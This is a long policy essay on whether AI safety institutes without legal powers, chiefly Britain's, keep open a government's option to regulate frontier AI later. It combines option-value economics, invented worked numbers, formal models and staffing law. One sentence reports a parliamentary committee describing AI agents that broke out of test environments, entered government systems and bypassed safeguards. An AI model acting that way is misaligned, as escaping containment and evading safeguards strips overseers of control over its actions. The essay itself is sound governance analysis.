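# Can an AI safety institute without powers become a regulator later? The option-value argument examined

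## Institutes without powers and the claim that they keep regulation possible

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as the same type of institution, a technical body inside government that works only on the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. Most of their work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as helping a user break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and of whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. They also do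 research, help develop technical standards and share findings with other governments.

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In April 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested over 30 models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

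IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Australian government announced its own institute in November 2025 and promised A$29.9 million to open it in early 2026. In December 2025 the government dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails, which were binding duties for high-risk AI. But in November 2026 it announced a statutory regulator.

Neither institute began with authority over companies. One defence of that choice uses the economic idea of option value, the extra expected benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. On this view, a government that sets up an advisory institute keeps a practical ability to regulate later, because a future regulator could take over the institute's staff, methods and relationships with developers and start work sooner than one that began from nothing.

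### When a developer refuses a test

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. A government spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with the company and had tested a competitor's most powerful model the week before (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story). The same month Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and points out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

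Regulatory powers are legal authority to demand information or access, set binding rules, stop an activity or impose penalties. A regulator holds at least some of them. MPs looked at what their absence means in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, guarantees neither access to models before release, nor disclosure of incidents, nor action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety. In each of those situations an institute and a regulator have different next steps:

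| Situation | Institute without powers | Regulator with powers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses a test before release | Staff ask again; ministers may press the company or name it in public | Officials issue a binding demand with a deadline, then impose a penalty |
| A test finds a danger that the developer disputes | Staff suggest fixes and inform ministers | Officials order the fix, or forbid release until the developer has made it |
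| The developer keeps quiet about an incident | Staff may never learn of it | Officials can penalise the failure to report |

A real regulator could take more or fewer of these steps depending on its statute and where the developer is based. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by academics and policy researchers, cautioned that fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour and that the UK could hardly block a release worldwide on its own. Even so, a company that ignores a regulator's demand breaks the law, whereas it is free to decline a request from the institute.

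Without powers, an institute is left with publicity and persuasion. In May 2024 the Commons science committee, in a statement on WiredGov, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. The committee was already worried by reports that the institute could not get access to some models, according to Computer Weekly. Narayan was still relying on persuasion in October 2026. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that he told developers in a speech that month, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

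A test that does go ahead produces no binding verdict either. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the institute would not designate any system as safe or take any responsibility for release decisions.

### Legal existence, powers and independence

People debating the institute in Britain often conflate three properties that a public body can have. It can have a statutory footing, which means an act of parliament establishes it and sets its functions. It can have powers over companies. It can also be independent of ministers, so that they cannot steer its findings or close it by administrative decision.

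A public body can be independent without having regulatory powers. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, has statutory independence from the health department, but the regulatory powers sit with the Information Commissioner's Office. The joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute offered that arrangement as a model for the UK institute. It also considered having secretaries of state penalise companies based on the institute's evidence. Those powers would not be independent of government, since ministers would be using them.

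The UK institute has none of the three properties. On its website, the text below de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes it as a research organisation within a government department.

People who follow the subject closely can blur the distinction. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making the institute an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards, and adds that the government has already promised "such a move from advisory to statutory body". The government's promise, made in its reply to MPs, was narrower. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers wanted to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, and treated binding rules for those developers as a separate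 matter for consultation. In Australia, a trade union leader similarly hoped that the new institute would help ensure that AI products complied with Australian law before they reached the market. But IAPP reported that under the government's plan the institute would monitor, test and share information.

The difference matters a good deal to the option-value argument because a statutory footing would protect the option to regulate without exercising it. The institute would be harder to close or redirect, but developers could still refuse to cooperate with it. Without that protection, the institute depends on ministers' continued interest. DSIT pledged annual funding to the end of the decade, but only if the institute kept demonstrating a need for it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body, is a discouraging precedent. Ministers intended to make it independent but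 never did, and according to the joint paper, this made it less effective.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. While the risks of frontier AI remain uncertain, it is reasonable to wait before imposing binding rules.
2. In the meantime an institute builds staff, methods and relationships that a regulator would need.
3. The state can hand these assets over, either by turning the institute into the regulator or by passing them to a separate one.
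4. The assets keep their value until the state needs them.
5. The state will act in time, early enough for a regulator to be working before the serious harm arrives.
6. No better way of keeping the option exists, such as passing powers now and leaving them dormant until ministers activate them.

If all six premises hold, a government that founds an institute and postpones legislation loses little by waiting. But some premises matter more than others. Someone could reject premise 1, think binding rules are overdue, and still want an institute. If premises 2 to 4 hold only in part, the argument is weaker but doesn't fail, because a regulator that inherits half the staff and has to rebuild half the tests still has a shorter lead time (the delay between the decision to regulate and the day a regulator is working). Premise 5 matters more, because if parliament never legislates, or legislates only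 after the harm, the option was worthless, however useful the institute's research may have been for other purposes.

Premises 2 and 5 also depend on each other. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes have probably negotiated better access to models because companies risk stronger enforcement if they do not cooperate. If that is right, voluntary access depends partly on developers believing that the state might legislate. A government that looks unlikely to legislate would then start to lose the relationships its institute was supposed to build, before any regulator could inherit them.

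Premise 6 is easy to overlook because it concerns what the government chose not to do. The joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute estimated that setting up a new regulatory function would take several years, and it suggested that ministers might hold powers to penalise companies in the meantime. Those powers would fill a gap that an institute alone leaves. The usual objection is that a law written early will be a bad one. The paper partly agreed, saying it was premature to fix technical thresholds in an act of parliament. It proposed delegating such details to departments, regulators and expert bodies, who could revise them as the technology changed. A dormant power could work in much the same way, so ignorance about the details is a weaker reason for passing no powers than it looks. The paper also warned that ministers might politicise enforcement, a problem that is harder to address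 through drafting.

### Who has made the argument

No minister in either country appears to have set out all six premises together. Policy papers state some of them, and ministers' statements imply others.

The clearest early version of the argument is in the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose*, published in June 2023, five months before the UK institute existed. In it, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research and test safe AI and aim to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. This proposal matches premises 2 and 3 almost word for word. Blair and Hague expected the control of AI to remain a research problem for a long time, and concluded that research and regulation had to sit unusually close together. They also wanted regulation that went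 well beyond the proposals of the time. Their reasoning has little to do with waiting, so the report supports building a regulator around a laboratory but gives no particular support to running the laboratory for years without the regulator.

Sunak argued for delay in a speech on 26 October 2023. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that he declined to "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The following month, DSIT said that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and that the institute's findings would inform the rules. This claim is narrower than the option-value argument. DSIT expected the institute to pass on knowledge and perhaps some tools, including methods for checking compliance, to a future regulatory framework.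 It did not propose to pass on the institute's people or its standing with developers, and it stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's premise that nobody understands AI on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak", given how much research had already mapped AI's social and ethical risks. His objection applies more to systems already in use than to frontier models, whose future abilities were hard to predict. But the case for waiting has since weakened for frontier models too. In September 2024, the joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute judged that current frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, and that restrictive rules were therefore unjustified. By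 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Much remains uncertain, but defenders of waiting can no longer assume that present risks are small.

The joint paper is also the fullest statement of premise 2. It said that legislation should "build regulatory capacity", allowed that a frontier AI regulator might eventually be necessary, and suggested that other regulators could share the institute's tools, access and information. But it opposed turning the institute into the regulator, because the institute would lose industry's trust if it enforced rules. The assets in premise 3 would therefore have to reach a regulator some other way. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies with an obvious interest in a testing body that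 could not give them orders, although the editors noted that contribution did not imply endorsement.

Ministers since 2024 have mostly said something different. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan repeated this in April 2026 and described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. Someone who believes existing regulators should handle AI rules has already made a choice about regulation and has less need to keep an option open. Only the remark about the evidence base could fit the option-value reading, and only if "government decisions" include a possible decision to regulate frontier developers directly.

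The assurances on record that governments will act in time do not specify what would trigger action. Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, promised in December 2025 to refine the national AI plan as the technology evolved and to "act decisively", in a statement quoted by IAPP. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and describes mounting pressure on him to legislate. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is one of the people best placed to judge, and she is not confident. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) quotes her as saying that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

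### The factory inspectors of 1833

Narayan came closest to a historical defence of the institute in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said that during the Industrial Revolution Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but the laws achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning, but said it established the principle that protecting people from new technology requires "institutions with deep expertise to act" as well as new laws. He then praised the AI Security Institute and its more than one hundred technical experts, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

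The comparison works as an answer to people who think a statute would be enough. Parliament had passed laws on child labour in mills in 1802 and 1819 but had left enforcement largely to local magistrates, and mill owners had ignored the rules. A frontier AI act could fail in the same way if nobody were competent to apply it, which is a good reason to accept premise 2.

The comparison fails because a precedent for the option-value argument would have to be a body that first advised without authority and received powers later. The Factory Act of 1833 both created the inspectors and gave them their powers. They could enter a working mill at any hour, question people under oath, make rules that bound the owners, and fine offenders as a magistrate could. Britain also had factory laws before 1833 but almost no capacity to enforce them, whereas today it has a well-staffed institute but no frontier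 AI law to enforce.

On premise 6, the history even counts against waiting, since Parliament gave four men full powers when they had hardly any experience and far too many mills to visit. Narayan's defenders could reply that factories were easier to inspect. An official who walked into a mill at night could see whether children were working there, but nobody can tell by looking whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and an inspector without the right tests would have little to base an order on. This difference supports building expertise early, but it does not explain why the powers should come later. The experts could develop their tests just as well, and perhaps with better access to the models, if they already had statutory powers.

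## What option value means, with a worked example

A state that is deciding whether to give its experts powers early or late has to choose under uncertainty. Economists have studied this kind of timing decision since the 1960s, mostly for forests and factories. Premise 1 of the argument, that it is reasonable to wait while the risks are uncertain, relies on their work. Their results hold only under certain conditions, which are easy to forget when talking about keeping options open.

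### Hospitals, forests and factories

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, asked when it is worth subsidising a service that private business cannot run at a profit. He had in mind services that people need rarely and unpredictably, and that nobody can bring back after they close. Healthy people benefit from living near a hospital, for example, because they may fall ill, but it earns nothing from them until they do, so it may close even though the town would have paid to keep it. Weisbrod called this willingness to pay option demand. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, objected that an option to buy has no value if sellers can charge each customer the most that customer would pay, as Weisbrod had assumed. He still thought the concept useful, because markets do fail to supply such services properly. An AI safety institute is a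 bit like the hospital. A regulator may never need its staff and equipment, but taxpayers support them because assembling them in an emergency would take too long.

Ten years later Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, turned to the different problem of when to take an irreversible step. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a planner can either clear for farming or preserve. If the planner preserves it for now, the next period will reveal whether it holds valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving it through both periods yields 320, while clearing it in the second yields 140. If it does not, preserving it through both periods yields only 60, while clearing it in the second still yields 140. Compared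 with committing today to preserve the forest forever, waiting lets the planner get 140 instead of 60 if the forest holds no valuable information, and gives up nothing if it does. Waiting is therefore worth 80 multiplied by the probability that the forest holds no such information.

Arrow and Fisher called this gain quasi-option value, to keep it apart from another "option value" that depends on people's dislike of risk and can be positive or negative. Theirs doesn't depend on attitudes to risk and is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the general result in a form that amounts to this:

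option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₁ is the later benefit of taking the irreversible step, B₀ is the later benefit of not taking it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the benefit someone can expect if they will learn the truth before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose now, based on averages. The difference is zero if the new information could never change the decision.

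Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The opportunity to build resembles a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost of building. A factory that would make a small profit on average may therefore be a bad investment today. Fisher showed that this option value is mathematically the same as the one in the forest example.

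Waiting is worthwhile only when the future is uncertain, the decision-maker will learn something useful in the meantime, and at least one of the choices is hard to reverse. Fisher states that without learning, nobody gains by postponing. People do seem to follow this logic. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that subjects who expected more information later took less irreversible positions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

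The gain from considering option value is not always large. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. Similarly, if a government badly misjudges how likely or severe the harm from AI is, a sophisticated analysis of the value of waiting probably won't make up for the error.

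### Laws and harms can both be hard to reverse

People who want to delay regulation usually treat the law as the irreversible step. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that regulatory regimes are stickier than one might expect, so a bad start can be hard to correct. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

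But waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where a government cannot recover the money it spent if it acts too early, or undo the warming if it acts too late. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how fast people learn compared with how fast the damage builds up. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be optimal when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. With realistic numbers, the studies it cites typically find that irreversible damage dominates, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon rather than waiting.

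Frontier AI involves both kinds of irreversibility. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are easy to copy, and a government cannot recall them once a hostile state has stolen them or a developer has published them. A flawed statute is also hard to undo, but parliament can make this easier by adding an expiry date, or by leaving thresholds to a regulator who can revise them, as Winter and Bullock recommend. I therefore expect the irreversibility of harm to matter more if the risk turns out to be severe, and the irreversibility of law to matter mainly if the risk turns out to be mild.

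### An option kept and an option bought

"Keeping the option to regulate" can mean two different things, and only one of them requires an institute.

A government keeps the first kind of option by not legislating. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the case for this in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). He argued that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they have new information, and that supporters of a rule should have to show that passing it today is worth the flexibility lost. He was not worried about a gap in the meantime, because American agencies already had more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. These rules and powers suit existing products better than frontier models, whose most serious risks may not show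 up as consumer complaints. Rinehart also wrote that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Someone has to do that detection, so even people who oppose new rules have a reason to fund a testing body.

The second kind of option costs money. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Rinehart's version preserves the state's right to legislate, and the spending Winter and Bullock propose makes that right more useful by shortening the lead time.

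Firms face a similar choice when they consider adopting AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a firm that deploys AI across its business now, one that waits, and one that runs a small pilot. Waiting keeps the firm flexible but builds no internal capability, while a pilot lets the firm learn and leaves the larger decision open. The pilot is worth its cost only if it changes what the firm can do when it makes that decision. The same test works well for an institute. Evaluations that no regulator could ever use add nothing to the option value, even if they are excellent science.

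The same paper repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions is not automatically a real option. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a genuine decision at the end. A parliament plainly has the right to legislate, but the limit on losses is much more doubtful. A firm that lets an option lapse loses only what it paid for it, while a state that fails to regulate in time may suffer the harm it was trying to learn about. Whether there is a genuine decision at the end depends on politics.

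Winter and Bullock support the option-value argument only in part. They praise the UK institute as world-leading and note that it has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, though they think even Britain spends far too little. But their programme also includes light legal duties: compulsory reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers and, later, independent audits. Their essay strongly supports building capacity early, but offers only weak support for building it inside a body that can only request cooperation.

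### What formal models of AI regulation conclude

Several economists have written mathematical models of how to regulate AI while society is still learning about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

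In this model, each year without a disaster slowly lowers society's estimate of the chance that one will happen. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which, if it is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under their formula, ten years without a disaster lower the chance only to about 13 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the potential damage grows too, and because a short delay loses little when the eventual benefits are so large.

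Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. A simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, could at least help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it had proved reasonably safe. They stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that nobody knows the true values of the key numbers, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrations.

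One assumption has drawn particular attention. Acemoglu and Lensman let society learn at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had already pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original result rested on the same idea, that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. His conclusions change with the type of learning:

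| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try some AI in order to learn |
| People learn in the lab | Learning makes no difference to the pace | Optimists slow down; learning does not change pessimists' pace |

Here, an optimist would adopt AI on present evidence and a pessimist would not. If people can learn about AI only by using it, delay has a hidden drawback because it also postpones the evidence.

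An AI safety institute tries to find dangerous abilities through lab learning, so that society doesn't have to discover them through use. Gans considers better lab learning a promising aim for policy, but notes that lab results are useful only if they carry over to the real world, which is harder when the effects depend on how people respond. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network probably carries over better than a test of how the model affects students' motivation. Gans also describes the capacity to respond to harm as insurance, which is close to Winter and Bullock's case for building institutions early.

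Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and may not care enough about harm to others. The best policy, judged by its worst possible result, is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology can scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Under certain technical conditions, this is also the only policy with the same worst-case guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. This matters because governments can easily promise to act later and then lose the incentive to do so. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds uncertainty about how productive safety research will be and allows that productivity to rise over time, so a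 later pause could achieve more than an early one.

Acemoglu and Lensman, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, favour slowing the technology rather than delaying regulation. Their policies preserve society's option to stop using or scaling it, which takes taxes, bans or caps, all of which need regulatory powers. Koh and Sanguanmoo do say that slower scaling would give governments time to build institutions, but in the option-value argument for an institute without powers, the institution grows while developers move at whatever speed they choose. Gans's results give more support to that course, at least for uses of AI that society can reverse. But all three papers give the planner or regulator control over adoption from the outset, so none of them shows what happens when a government has to pass a law first and may fail to do so.

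### A worked example with invented numbers

A much simpler formula can bring in the missing law. Let p be the chance that the risk proves severe, and q the chance that the state then sees this and acts. B(L) is the benefit of regulating after lead time L, so it shrinks as the lead time grows, and C is the cost of the institute. Then:

value of waiting = p × q × B(L) − C

A state that never regulates and has no institute scores zero, and the other values are relative to that. If the risk proves mild, a state that waited doesn't regulate.

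The numbers in this example are invented to show how the argument works, not to estimate the size of the real risk. Suppose p, the probability that the risk is severe, is 0.3. Regulating now gains 60 if the risk is severe and loses 20 if it is mild, because the rules then hold back useful products needlessly. The expected value of regulating now is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20, or 4.

Now suppose the state could wait, learn for free which case it faces, and regulate instantly. It would gain 60 in the severe case and lose nothing in the mild one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 60 = 18. Fisher's formula gives an option value of 18 − 4 = 14. Real states need time to set up a regulator, and the delay reduces this gain. Suppose B is only 20 without an institute, because the rules arrive late, and 45 with one, because the regulator starts sooner. The institute costs 1. The table gives the results for two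 sets of assumptions about q.

| Policy | q | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | not applicable | not applicable | 0 | 4 |
| Wait without an institute | 1 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait with an institute | 1 | 45 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Wait without an institute | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Wait with an institute | 0.4 | 45 | 1 | 4.4 |

The option-value argument is most persuasive if the state is certain to act when it should. Waiting is then better than regulating now even without an institute, and an institute roughly doubles the value of waiting. In the last two rows the state is less reliable, and it is half as likely to act with an institute as without one, perhaps because ministers feel that they have already dealt with the problem. The institute still shortens the lead time, but the value of waiting falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.4.

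With these numbers, q has to fall a long way before the institute leaves the state worse off. If q is 0.8 without an institute, the institute is worth having as long as q stays above about 0.43 with one. A drop to 0.6 would still leave the state better off, at 7.1 against 4.8. If the institute has no effect on q, it is worth having even when the state is unlikely to act, because q only has to be above 0.13. A sceptic therefore has to show that having an institute makes governments considerably slower to legislate, not just that they are slow.

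That margin depends on how much lead time the institute saves. Suppose its staff, methods and relationships are hard to pass on, so that B rises from 20 only to 25. Then the institute does harm if q falls from 0.8 to below about 0.77, a drop too small for anyone to measure. We therefore can't judge the quality of what the institute passes on separately from the politics of using it.

### What the formula leaves out

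B(L) allows for the lead time after the state decides to regulate, but not for the months or years it spends deciding. Suppose the severe harm might arrive during that period, and that regulating afterwards would achieve nothing. Even if q is 1, a one-in-three chance of this makes waiting without an institute no better than regulating now. With the institute, the chance would have to reach about 63 percent. The institute therefore gives the state a good deal of protection, provided it doesn't also encourage ministers to take longer to decide.

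The example also understates the case for waiting by assuming that a law passed now works at once. In practice, a new regulator would need time to hire staff and develop tests. If those delays cut the gain in the severe case from 60 to about 47, regulating now would be worth nothing. But a state that waits would begin this work only once it is convinced of the danger. The harm from a slow start depends on when the danger arrives, which nobody knows.

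The number q also combines two steps, since the state has to notice the danger and then act on it. A competent institute should improve the first. Suppose it raises the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.95, while the chance that ministers act on what they know falls from 1 to 0.42. q is then about 0.4, as in the last row of the table. A state can therefore become less likely to regulate even if its institute is very good at its job.

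The formula also leaves out false alarms. A state that waits might wrongly conclude that a mild risk is severe and pass the costly rules anyway. If it makes this mistake one time in ten when the risk is mild, the expected value of waiting falls by 1.4. Better tests should reduce such mistakes, but Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials with more capacity to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Their answer is oversight by elected politicians.

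In expected-value terms, a small chance of catastrophe is also equivalent to a moderate loss that is certain. Many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the catastrophe, and for them the severe case should count for more than its probability suggests. Giving it more weight makes early regulation look better and a low q more alarming.

The example compares waiting with only one kind of law, a heavy one. A lighter law, of the kind that premise 6 rules out, might give a regulator powers to demand information and test models, and leave stricter rules dormant until ministers activate them. Suppose this law gained 50 in the severe case and lost only 3 in the mild one. It would be worth 12.9, slightly more than the 12.5 from waiting with an institute and a state that never fails to act. If q is 0.8, waiting is worth 9.8. Ministers might never activate the dormant rules, but the regulator's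 powers to demand information and test models would not depend on a later vote in parliament.

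## Staff: can expertise be built early and handed over?

In the worked example, the institute was worth having because it shortened the wait for a working regulator. It would most likely do this through its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the UK institute's "most critical asset", and few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. But a future regulator benefits only if it needs their skills and if enough of them are still at the institute to transfer when the law passes.

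### Headcount, money and pay

The UK institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). It had about 200 staff in total, including policy, operations and national security staff, according to its advertisement for a new director. The institute reached this size about three years after the taskforce launched in April 2023.

The Star put the government's total backing at £360 million in May 2026. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying over how many years. Neither figure is an annual budget, though people discussing the institute in late 2026 cited about £80 million a year. According to The Star, the institute's American counterpart would receive some $10 million in 2026. Ten times that, the ratio Winter and Bullock gave, is about £75 million,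 which roughly supports the £80 million figure.

Australia's A$29.9 million is worth about £15 million. The UK institute spends around £375,000 a year per member of staff, if the £75 million figure is right. At that rate, the Australian money would support 40 people for one year or ten people for four. An institute that bought less computing power could employ more people. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the Australian institute was still recruiting in March 2026. When the government announced a statutory regulator that November, the institute had had only months to build expertise that the regulator could use.

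The Star reports that technical staff below the senior leaders at Britain's AISI can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Their pay consists of a base salary and a technical talent allowance, according to AISI's *Careers*. AISI offered its next director £100,000 to £162,500. Other staff earn much less. The job advertisement *Head of Business Operations* offered £67,250 to £79,440. A regulator that inherited these arrangements would pay its engineers far more than many of its lawyers and inspectors.

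### Fast hiring and two-year terms

Civil service jobs in Britain normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which can take months. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for a quicker way to hire. The Commission gave it "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments of a defined kind without seeking approval for each person. In return, the institute interviewed candidates repeatedly on technical skill and behaviour, and reported on whom it hired. The Commission later expanded this pilot and offered the approach to other organisations.

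These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission (2024) lets departments themselves approve appointments without open competition for up to two years, below the most senior grades. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed at senior pay levels between April and October 2025, including its heads of testing and alignment. All 15 had 24-month terms. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* explains that the institute used short-term appointments for skills the civil service lacked.

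Two years is short compared with the time it takes to make a law. A two-year post that began when the institute opened in November 2023 ended in November 2025, with no frontier AI bill before Parliament. The 15 senior terms will run out during 2027 unless the institute extends them or their holders win permanent jobs. A government that wants to keep the option to regulate therefore has to keep renewing the team after first funding it.

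### How staff move to a new body

The UK institute's staff are civil servants, so their legal employer is the Crown. If the new regulator were also part of the civil service, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is, they would keep the same employer and ministers could move them by reorganising departments. This can be quick. On 13 October 2025, the government announced that DSIT would absorb Building Digital UK, a broadband agency, on 1 November (DSIT 2026). The UK Space Agency's move took from August 2025 to April 2026. These were easy cases, since both agencies already belonged to DSIT and neither needed new powers.

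If the regulator sat outside the civil service, as the communications regulator Ofcom does, AISI's staff would have a new employer. When a British business changes hands, regulations known as TUPE transfer employees' contracts automatically, but they exclude reorganisations of public administration. Government policy is to give public employees similar protection anyway. An act that creates a public body usually lets ministers make a transfer scheme, a legal document that moves specified staff and their contracts on a set date. Pensions need separate arrangements, and staff would not want to lose the employer contributions AISI advertises, which are 28.97 percent of base salary.

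In Australia, the institute's staff are public servants in the industry department. The Public Service Act 1999 allows the Public Service Commissioner to move them to another agency without their consent when the government rearranges its functions. The Commissioner can also make them employees of a public body outside the service. The competition regulator employs its staff under this act. The corporate regulator, ASIC, stopped doing so in 2019 to recruit and pay specialists more flexibly, and an AI regulator might want the same freedom.

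In both countries, then, the law is a minor obstacle. However, it only transfers existing contracts, and much of an institute's expertise is not under a lasting contract. An employee with four months left on a fixed term would still have only four months left after the move. A secondee still works for the university or company that lent them, so the new body would need a fresh agreement with the lender, and a regulator could hardly keep someone on loan from a company it might investigate. AISI also hires technical staff of almost any nationality, and a new employer would need its own licence to sponsor those on sponsored visas.

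Financial interests may also stop people from moving. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A regulator would probably have to ask anyone who worked on a case involving a developer to sell their shares in it, and some specialists would refuse.

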